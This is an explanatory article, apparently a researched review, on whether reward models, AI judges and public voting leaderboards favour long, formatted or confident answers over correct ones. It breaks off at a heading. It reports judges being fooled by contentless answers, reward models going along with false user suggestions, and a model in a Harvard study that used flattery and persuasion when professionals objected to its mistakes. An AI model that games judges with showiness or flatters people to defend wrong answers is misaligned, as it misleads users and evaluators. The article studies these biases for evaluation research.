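# Whether AI evaluations that reward impressive outputs select for showiness over correctness

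## What it means for an evaluation to favour showiness

An AI evaluation scores what an AI model produces. Some evaluations compare the output with a known right answer. In many others, a person or a second AI model scores the output or picks the better of two. Developers use the scores to compare models, to choose which version to release and to train the next one. They rely on these judgments because much of what people ask of language models, such as advice, summaries and essays, has no answer key, and because checking a long answer properly takes time and expertise. A reader in a hurry can mistake an impressive answer for a correct one, and researchers disagree about how much such mistakes distort how models are compared and how they learn to write.

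### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. In this thought experiment, a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom and counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The right answer is quantum superposition, the condition of being in two states at once. A similar-sounding wrong answer is quantum entanglement, which concerns linked particles. Each answer can be one plain sentence or a polished version that adds a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, so there are four answers and six possible pairs.

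| Pair | What a choice between them can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correct plain, wrong plain | Whether the reader notices the error |
| Correct polished, wrong polished | Whether the reader notices the error |
| Correct polished, wrong plain | Very little, since accuracy and polish favour the same answer |
| Correct plain, wrong polished | Whether polish outweighs the error |
| Correct plain, correct polished | A taste for polish, which may be reasonable |
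| Wrong plain, wrong polished | A taste for polish where neither answer is right |

The top four pairs are decisive pairs, because exactly one answer is correct. The bottom two are tied pairs.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave three of the four answers to a reward model, an AI model that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. It scored the plain correct answer 4.48, the plain wrong answer 4.47 and the polished wrong answer 4.66. Getting the physics wrong lowered the score by 0.01, while adding a decorative clause raised it by 0.19.

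That example was picked as an illustration. For the full test, Liu and colleagues collected correct and wrong answers to questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and produced each in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings, lists and bold type. They then tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best overall result scored the correct answer higher in 89.0% of pairs where that answer had the richer style and in 74.7% where the styles matched. Where the wrong answer had the richer style, the figure was 46.6%, below the 50% expected by chance.

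The reward model picked the correct answer 74.7% of the time when the two answers matched in style, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer was better presented. The second figure alone would not show a preference for polish, because a reader who cannot spot errors would also choose the wrong answer about half the time. The 28-point drop shows that presentation affected the model's choices.

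Those figures date from 2024, and later results are more mixed. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on 26 million curated comparisons, vary much less in accuracy with style. The gap returned when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained on an older public dataset and measured 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the same three groups of pairs. Correction can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favoured the padded versions, but several newer ones penalised padding so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

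### Judges, checkers and the things they measure

An evaluation favours showiness over correctness when showy features raise scores enough to place wrong answers above right ones. An answer is correct if it meets the task's own standard of being right, whoever judges it. Showy features improve a judge's opinion of an answer without making it more correct, such as needless length, heavy formatting or unearned confidence. An answer's apparent quality is how good it seems to the judge at the time, which may differ from its actual quality, meaning how good it proves when someone checks it fully.

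Confidence should be considered separately, because an evaluation can misjudge it even when two answers tie on correctness. A wrong answer does less damage if it opens by admitting doubt than if it is stated flatly. Fein and colleagues therefore propose ranking answers, from best to worst, as correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and direct. All five of their reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

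A judge is a person or an AI model that scores answers by reading them. A checker is a program that tests answers by a fixed procedure. Chess engines, test suites for code and proof assistants are examples. Ground truth is the trusted record of which answers are correct, and researchers measure judges against it. Liu and colleagues took their ground truth from test suites for code, answer keys for mathematics and human annotators for facts.

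The reference scores used to check a judge can be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a yes-or-no question where the correct reply, "no", had a reference score of 2 and a longer, incoherent reply had a 4. A judge that matched those scores would look accurate but would have the bias under study.

Reward models matter beyond evaluation because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions. They collect human choices between answers and train a reward model on them. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. For a question x, a chosen answer y₁ and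 a rejected answer y₂, training the reward model R means making this quantity small:

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula's value shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected answer's score. The formula has no term for correctness, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer can therefore raise an answer's score. Wang and colleagues cite open datasets in which people chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time. Reward models amplified this mild preference into a strong link between length and score.

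### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that evaluations reward showiness can mean any of the following:

- A judge sometimes prefers a wrong answer that looks better.
- A leaderboard (a ranking of models) built on such judgements, as Chatbot Arena builds one from visitors' votes, puts models in the wrong order.
- Models that developers select or train on the score become showier and less correct.

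A judge can make many mistakes without spoiling the order of the models. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their errors are independent. A alone is right on 32% of questions, B alone on 12%, and the other 56% give tied pairs. Take a judge with the accuracy of the leading reward model in *RM-Bench*, and let it toss a coin on tied pairs. If both models write in the same style, A wins about 55% of comparisons:

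0.32 × 0.747 + 0.12 × 0.253 + 0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

Although the judge errs on a quarter of the decisive pairs, A still comes first. If B polishes its answers while A's stay plain, the judge's accuracy drops to 46.6% where A is right and rises to 89.0% where B is right. A's share falls to 44%, which puts the weaker model ahead. If polish also wins B three-quarters of the tied pairs, A's share falls to 30%. A bias that helps all the models equally does not change their order, but the ranking goes wrong when the weaker model is showier by enough to outweigh its lower accuracy.

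In practice, comparing models' answers often ranks the models in nearly the same order as accuracy does. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had an AI judge compare answers to questions from five benchmarks with known answers. On four of the five, the resulting ranking of models correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy (1 would mean the same order), even though about 58% of the pairs were tied. They did not test models tuned to win such comparisons or tasks without ground truth, where problems seem most likely.

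In an older experiment, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) prepared twelve sets of answers to 40 general questions, varying factual errors, language errors and length, and computed chess-style ratings from a judge's choices. With GPT-4 as the judge, full-length correct answers rightly came first at 1482, but full-length answers with about three minor factual errors were wrongly rated above short correct answers, at 1206 against 1096.

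A wrong ranking affects models only if developers act on it, and they can choose not to. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, an open language model. Its developers chose a version that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that AI judges rated highest for chat. Developers can also use checkers to supply the reward for part of training.

A model can become showier without becoming less correct. Lambert prints two answers from related models, one before and one after training on preferences. The later answer is longer and full of headings and bold type, but he finds the information in the two similar. Correctness does sometimes suffer. Lambert also quotes the developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models, who found in 2023 that preference training improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Evaluators therefore have to measure wordiness and accuracy separately,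 because an increase in one doesn't show whether the other has fallen.

### When style is part of the quality

Preferring the better-presented answer is not in itself an error. Layout can help a reader find the step they need, and a clear explanation can make a correct fact usable. Lambert defends RLHF against the charge that it only transfers style, arguing that presentation affects how people take in information. He compares a one-sentence reply on how to sleep better with a reply that sorts the advice into things to try tonight and daily habits. The second may well be more useful to someone who can't sleep.

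Length is harder to assess because a longer answer may also be more complete. Wu and Aji told their AI judges to assess level of detail, alongside helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A judge that marked down a 50-word answer for lacking detail was to that extent following instructions. Ranking the short, correct answer below a longer one with several false statements was harder to justify.

The same doubt applies to *RM-Bench*. Its short chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its detailed correct ones average 351, so the short answers must leave a lot out, and a judge who gives credit for coverage has some reason to prefer the long ones. That reason is weaker in mathematics, where the short correct solutions average 319 tokens and the detailed ones 500. Yet the leading reward model picked the correct solution in only 28.4% of the mathematics pairs where the wrong one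 had the richer style. Completeness probably explains part of the preference for long answers in chat, but it can hardly explain a result so far below chance in a subject where the final answer is either right or wrong.

Whether a feature counts as showiness depends on what it does for the reader. An extra paragraph raises actual quality if it supplies a missing step, but only apparent quality if it restates the conclusion more confidently. Readers may find the two hard to tell apart at a glance. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or even trustworthy to users who judge quickly.

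### How far a task can be checked

Tasks differ in how easily anyone can check whether an answer is correct. The easiest to check are verifiable tasks, where a program can run code against tests or compare a number with the known solution, and formatting does not affect the result. However, Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, observes that a benchmark with numerical answers tests the solution and not the reasoning behind it, and that some widely used benchmarks contain mislabelled items.

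Some tasks have a standard of correctness that only an expert can apply, and only slowly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes AI systems that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes drafting a legal judgment. The drafts did very well on style and language. They looked formally correct, and at first they seemed legally valid to the jury. On closer examination, none was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the appropriate provisions. Even specialists needed a careful reading of the law to see that the drafts were worse than they looked.

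Open-ended tasks are at the far end, with neither a checker nor an answer key. Informed people may never agree on which of two poems is better, and in that case there is no ground truth that could show a judge to be biased. An open-ended answer can still contain false statements, and a single request may have both checkable and open-ended parts. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but nobody can check the poem's quality that way, and a judge who gives a single overall score may rank a charming poem that breaks the rule above a clumsy one that follows it.

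## What human and AI judges reward

A judge who knows the subject can confirm part of an answer from memory, and one with a search engine or a code editor can confirm more. Judges can't check the rest, so they rely on features that anyone can see, such as length, layout and tone.

### What judges can see and check

Visitors to LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *LMArena is a cancer on AI* quoted the site's instruction to decide "which answer best fits your needs". The commenter pointed out that a voter may need entertainment or help winning an argument, so accuracy may not come first.

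Paid raters get fuller instructions but little time. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired native English speakers online and showed them a prompt with two answers. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, for 30 pence a pair. Another group looked for specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, for 60 pence a pair. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on an overall judgement of two answers, and less than three minutes checking both for at least seven kinds of error. Few people could check every claim in two news summaries that quickly.

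AI judges work from even less outside information. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 questions, scores answers. The judge, a language model, first writes its own answer. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, reasons in writing and rates the difference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, so that a bias toward the first or second answer does not decide the result. No step compares either answer with a verified solution, so a judge that gets the question wrong may well prefer the wrong answer. A reward model has even less information, since it reads only the question and one answer, and it returns a number without writing out any reasons.

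Some faults are much easier to see than others. Hosking and colleagues had several workers mark the same answers and measured how far they agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because a false date, for example, looks just like a true one.

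The overall scores reflected this difference. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. The workers who gave these scores had not been looking for particular faults. When workers checked for errors first, their overall scores followed the errors more closely, so the order of the questions on a rating form makes some difference.

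A poor first impression can also affect judgements that should be independent of it. To test workers' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Workers scored it lower more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although being off topic does not make an answer less accurate. The researchers suspect that workers decided early that an answer was bad and then judged it more likely to contain errors.

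### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether tone affects the errors people notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar. Other instructions asked for simple or complex wording, and some answers were written without any style instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

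| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported a little over half the error rate that the researchers found in cautious answers, but less than a tenth of the rate the researchers found in assertive ones. As a result, the crowdworkers judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate of the three groups, although the researchers found them to be the least accurate.

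The researchers' figures are rough. They had 300 examples across five styles, or about 60 for each, so only a handful of answers separates one style from the next. The researchers also knew what they were testing and describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Even so, these problems can hardly explain the whole gap between the two groups of readers, which is more than 22 percentage points for assertive answers and about five for cautious ones.

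Complex wording did not mislead people about the facts in the same way. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer in the complex answers. But complex wording seemed to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of those answers and the crowdworkers in only 3.2%. People can notice repetition without looking anything up, so the crowdworkers' mistakes did not all come from missing information.

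Answers perceived as more assertive also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. It is hard to know whether assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may sound assured because it is good.

The crowdworkers in the error-checking group were looking for mistakes, but they missed false claims rather than noticing them and excusing them because the prose was good. A judge who misses errors needs more time, knowledge or tools, while one who sees an error and still prefers the more impressive answer needs different instructions or a better reason to care about accuracy.

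### Programmers who could run the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave their judges more time and better tools. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. By their count, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% contained redundant or irrelevant material. In a larger sample of 2,000 questions, its answers used more confident wording than the human ones and fewer tentative words such as "perhaps".

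The researchers then asked 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Both answers appeared in the same fonts and code formatting. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or about two minutes per answer. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not visit Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All tested code from at least one answer.

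These participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers more correct on average, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21. Yet they failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers. Kabir and colleagues found that errors were especially hard to catch when checking meant running a program or working through long documentation.

When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly. Someone who always chose its answer without reading it would have been wrong about 63% of the time. The 77% is also based on only about 20 choices.

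Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. One said ChatGPT's style felt as if it was trying to teach them something. Familiarity with a topic had no significant connection with missing errors, although a study of 12 people could have detected only a strong one.

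Neither study varied the time allowed or had novices and specialists judge the same answers, so neither can show how much extra time or expertise would help judges. The Polish jurors who assessed AI-drafted judgments seem to have needed both.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but people may check their output less as obvious mistakes become rarer. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described a March paper on service workers who neglected to check AI-written content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. It also described a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group professionals who tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model's replies used persuasion, including flattery. Both groups were using AI at work rather than scoring it, so the findings are only indirect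 evidence about evaluations. They suggest that asking a model to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking it.

### The dispute over public votes

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, argues that public voting rewards appearance over accuracy. It claims that LMArena's voters skim for two seconds and choose whichever answer is longer, more heavily formatted or livelier. In its best-known example, a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one to an answer that correctly explained that they differ. The rectangular pan covers 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's 64.

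In another example, a voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Both examples show that voters make such mistakes, but not how often. Surge AI also did its own review of 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every comparison required a choice between two answers, a voter choosing at random would disagree with Surge AI about half the time. Taken at face value, then, the votes contained no information about quality as Surge AI judges it.

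That is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between eight leading models' scores on Chatbot Arena and their scores on HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Combining thousands of votes can reveal a weak preference for better answers, but votes unrelated to quality could not produce that correlation. Surge AI may have reviewed an unusual set of votes or disagreed with many of them on matters of taste. It gives no data for the claim that voters decide in two seconds.

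Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it promotes Antidote, its own alternative to LMArena. In the business analysis *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, Sacra describes Surge AI's public benchmarks as a way to help sell research, data or evaluation products. This interest does not make the criticism wrong. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal also warn about "apathetic" voters, who have no particular reason to vote correctly, and argue that a ranking can become unreliable even if only 10% of votes are poor.

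Both sides are guessing at how many voters are apathetic. In its advertisement for Antidote, Surge AI claims that almost everyone visits LMArena for free access to the best models and votes only because the site asks. One Hacker News commenter objected that he asks about niche subjects he knows thoroughly, so he can easily spot mistakes, and assumed that others do the same. Another noted that anyone willing to make an effort could have settled both of Surge AI's examples by measuring the pans or watching the first half-hour of the film. If that is right, the voters lacked motivation more than ability.

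LMArena has defended human preferences as subjective, diverse and necessary for building better AI. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, had already acknowledged in *Does style matter?* (2024) that length and formatting affect votes, but argued that people naturally care about an answer's presentation as well as its content. LMArena has also acknowledged in an announcement that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking facts by hand is slow. It has added a ranking that combines votes with a separate measure of factual accuracy, though visitors have to switch it on.

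### What AI judges mark down

An AI judge reads an entire answer before scoring it, so it might seem less likely than a hurried voter to reward appearances. Feuer and colleagues tested this by altering the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard-Auto. They asked it for an overall verdict and for comparisons of the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, without telling it which criterion mattered most.

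The four judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models under test, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. Completeness came next at 0.963, then correctness at 0.881 and safety at 0.727. Conciseness had almost no correlation with the overall score, at 0.114.

The near-perfect correlation for style does not prove that style decided the verdict. A model that writes well may also tend to be correct, and the correlation for correctness was high too. The judge may also have formed an overall opinion first and let it influence the separate scores, as Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have done. The correctness score was itself only the judge's opinion, which nobody checked against an answer key.

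A second test gives firmer evidence because the researchers changed the answers directly. They took one highly ranked model's answers and made several versions, each with a single kind of change. In one version, they altered an important fact by hand, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. For the others, GPT-4o mini, which also served as the judge, rewrote the answers to be as short as possible, repetitive and bland, or sarcastic, with instructions to leave the facts alone.

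Putting an important false statement in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, and bland wording lowered it by 8%. Shortening the answers lowered the score by 63%. Sarcasm lowered it by 96%, about seven times as much as the false statements did.

Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that AI judges give more weight to style than to facts is broader than their experiment supports, because the changes were not equally easy to notice. Sarcasm is obvious to any reader, but noticing that "always" should be "never" requires knowing the subject. The judge may have missed many of the errors, just as the crowdworkers did. An answer with one altered fact may also still be mostly correct, while one that a model has compressed as far as possible may have lost useful explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who used this judge would have gained far more from long, polite answers than from correct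 ones. However, the judges in both tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may spot more errors.

Researchers have also shown that answers without any content can win high scores from AI judges.

Reward models can respond to small features of presentation. *RM-Bench* tested formatting as a whole, whereas *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines such features individually. Its measures include the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in an answer.

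### When the reward model can tell which answer is right

For most of these results, it is hard to tell whether the judge missed an error or noticed it and gave it too little weight. Fein and colleagues separated the two by finding questions on which a reward model already scored the correct answer highest, then adding a user's suggested answer to the question. Because the model had already ranked the answers correctly, a false suggestion gave it no good reason to change its preference.

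All five reward models nevertheless went along with false suggestions, at rates from 24% to 63%. Ignorance cannot explain this, though it might explain the missed errors in Feuer's experiment. The reward models' penalty for hedging also suggests a cause other than ignorance, since a hedge leaves the content of a correct answer unchanged.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour high confidence on questions where they can identify the correct answer and low confidence where they cannot, as they ideally would. They attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to a correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. The correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and its ability to identify the correct answer was a modest 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst. A label claiming high confidence could therefore earn a reward even when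 the reward model could not tell right from wrong.

Every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested also showed some preference for particular positions when they moved the correct answer among A to D in multiple-choice questions or changed its place in a written list. The differences ranged from 2% to 28%. Position bias is separate from showiness, but it can add to or cancel the effect of a showy answer, which is why Arena-Hard-Auto judges each pair twice.

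### Whether AI judges favour their own family

An AI judge may also favour answers that resemble its own writing. Feuer and colleagues call this preference well established among language models. Fein and colleagues cite a finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. This is a problem when a company uses one of its models to judge another, or when a researcher uses one company's model to compare models from several companies.

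A higher score for a related model does not by itself prove favouritism, because the related model may have written the better answer. Fein and colleagues approached the problem by measuring style. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and text in its usual manner gets a higher one. For each answer, they calculated how probable it was according to one model, adjusted for length, and subtracted the typical figure from a panel of other models:

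Δs = s(model) − median of s(other models)

Here s is the answer's log-probability per byte. A high Δs means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability than the other models do, so the answer resembles that model's style in particular. Subtracting the panel's figure matters because every language model assigns a high probability to ordinary, fluent text.

The researchers used ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to compare Δs with the scores that the five reward models gave to 4,800 answers to real users' requests. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. For some language models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation.

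The reward models favoured some models' styles and penalised others. Bias towards models from the judge's own family is only one case of this, so choosing a judge from an unrelated family would not guarantee neutral treatment. However, the requests had no answer key, and Fein and colleagues could not hold quality constant, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in how well the models answered. They describe the style signal as entangled with content, which makes it difficult to correct.

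### Which biases shrink with stronger judges

People and AI judges reward several of the same qualities. Hosking's crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, and Feuer's judge heavily penalised short ones. Crowdworkers scored assertive answers higher, and reward models marked down hedging. Some of Kabir's programmers liked ChatGPT's polite tone, and sarcasm reduced a model's score from an AI judge to almost nothing. Some agreement is expected, since developers train reward models on human choices and design AI judges to predict them. In Feuer's comparison of eight leading models, scores from Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.81. An AI judge that reproduces human votes this well may also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

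Better judges are less prone to some of these biases, but not all. The five reward models in Fein's study include an older one, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones that are at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Three of the newer ones are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. In the table, the figures for accepting suggestions cover only questions that the reward model could answer without help.

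| Reward model | Accepts a false suggestion | Accepts a true suggestion | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Average sensitivity to a model's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.08 |

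The two Qwen models are the easiest to compare because they had the same training and differ mainly in size. The larger one has about 13 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It accepted far fewer false suggestions than the smaller one and more true ones, and its confidence matched its correctness somewhat better. The two were about equally sensitive to other models' styles. A generally strong reward model can still be very deferential. The Allen Institute's model, for example, accepted nearly every true suggestion but also most of the false ones.

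All five reward models penalized hedging, including the larger and more capable ones. The older model's preference for padding had largely disappeared in the newer models, but developers had trained the newer ones on data curated to discourage wordiness. This suggests the change came more from deliberate correction than from a better ability to identify correct answers.

Among the general-purpose judges that Feuer and colleagues tested, the link between style and overall score was almost perfect regardless of the judge's ability, from GPT-3.5 to the much stronger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Remeli and Hardt's more recent rankings mostly matched accuracy, which is more encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of style.

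Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from finished reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for wordy correct answers, did the same for concise correct ones and took the difference, which gives a direction p associated with wordiness. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along that direction:

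h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here p is a unit vector, and p · h measures how strongly the answer's representation points towards wordiness. The reward model calculates its score from h′ instead of h. If length and correctness lie along separate directions, this removes the effect of length without changing the judgement of correctness.

The method worked well for length. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on a separate set of answers fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics questions, removing the length bias raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length was not the main reason the models chose wrong answers to those questions.

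The same approach reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. After the correction, the models favoured hedged answers more often on questions they had misjudged, and still preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly. The approach did not work for agreement with the user. Reducing the reward models' acceptance of false suggestions also reduced their acceptance of true ones or caused other losses.

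## From single judgements to model rankings

Random mistakes by voters tend to cancel out on a leaderboard that combines thousands of votes, but mistakes that consistently favour one model's style remain however many votes the site collects. How much they distort a ranking depends partly on how the site turns votes into scores.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena who compare two anonymous answers can vote for either one, call it a tie or mark both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. Visitors can then continue the conversation with a new pair of models, which both receive the winning answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* is based on 140,000 votes from 2025. About 70% of them were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes.

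Arena discards some votes before it computes the scores, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the main filters. One limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. These filters may catch some of the apathetic voters that Zhao and colleagues worry about, but none checks whether the winning answer was correct.

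A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

This is the same logistic function that developers use to train reward models, with one strength per model instead of one score per answer. Two equally strong models each win half the time. If A beats B in two-thirds of their battles and B beats C in two-thirds of theirs, the two odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1. The formula therefore predicts that A will beat C four times out of five, even if A and C have never been compared.

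A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe this as a logistic regression in *Chatbot Arena*. By 2024 they had more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena gives less weight to each vote from pairings that still occur more often than others.

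Leaderboards convert the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. The gaps between the top models are often smaller. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking software, gives an example based on votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points, ahead of an earlier preview of the same model with 1098. That 26-point lead means an expected win rate of about 54%.

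The preview's score had a 95% confidence interval from 1082 to 1114, which overlapped with the intervals of several models below it. Arena now shows this uncertainty as a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. The preview could have ranked anywhere from second to sixth among the ten models in the example. More votes would narrow this range, but they would not correct a preference that most voters share, so a very precise ranking can still be wrong.

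### Adjusting for style

In 2024, LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It suspected length and formatting, and introduced an adjustment called style control. This adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A − γ·z))

Here z is a list of four differences between the answers: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The weights in γ measure how much each difference affects votes. For length, the difference is

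(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in tokens by the two answers' total makes it proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short. The value is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the values so that it could compare the weights.

The regression estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. It can separate them because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter, and its win rate changes accordingly. The adjusted strength estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

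Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An advantage of one unit in the rescaled length difference would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. The small weights for formatting are therefore hard to interpret separately from length.

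Adjusting for all four features changed the 2024 ranking as follows. Models that were statistically tied shared a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
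| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The top model kept its rank, while the two small models fell well below most of the larger ones. The new ranking was closer to what users had told LMSYS about Claude, but the prompts had no answer key, so LMSYS could not test whether it also better reflected the models' accuracy.

Style also affected rankings on another leaderboard a year later. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes from people chatting on Scale AI's own platform, who occasionally compare their current model with another. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting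 alone.

### How Arena applies style control now

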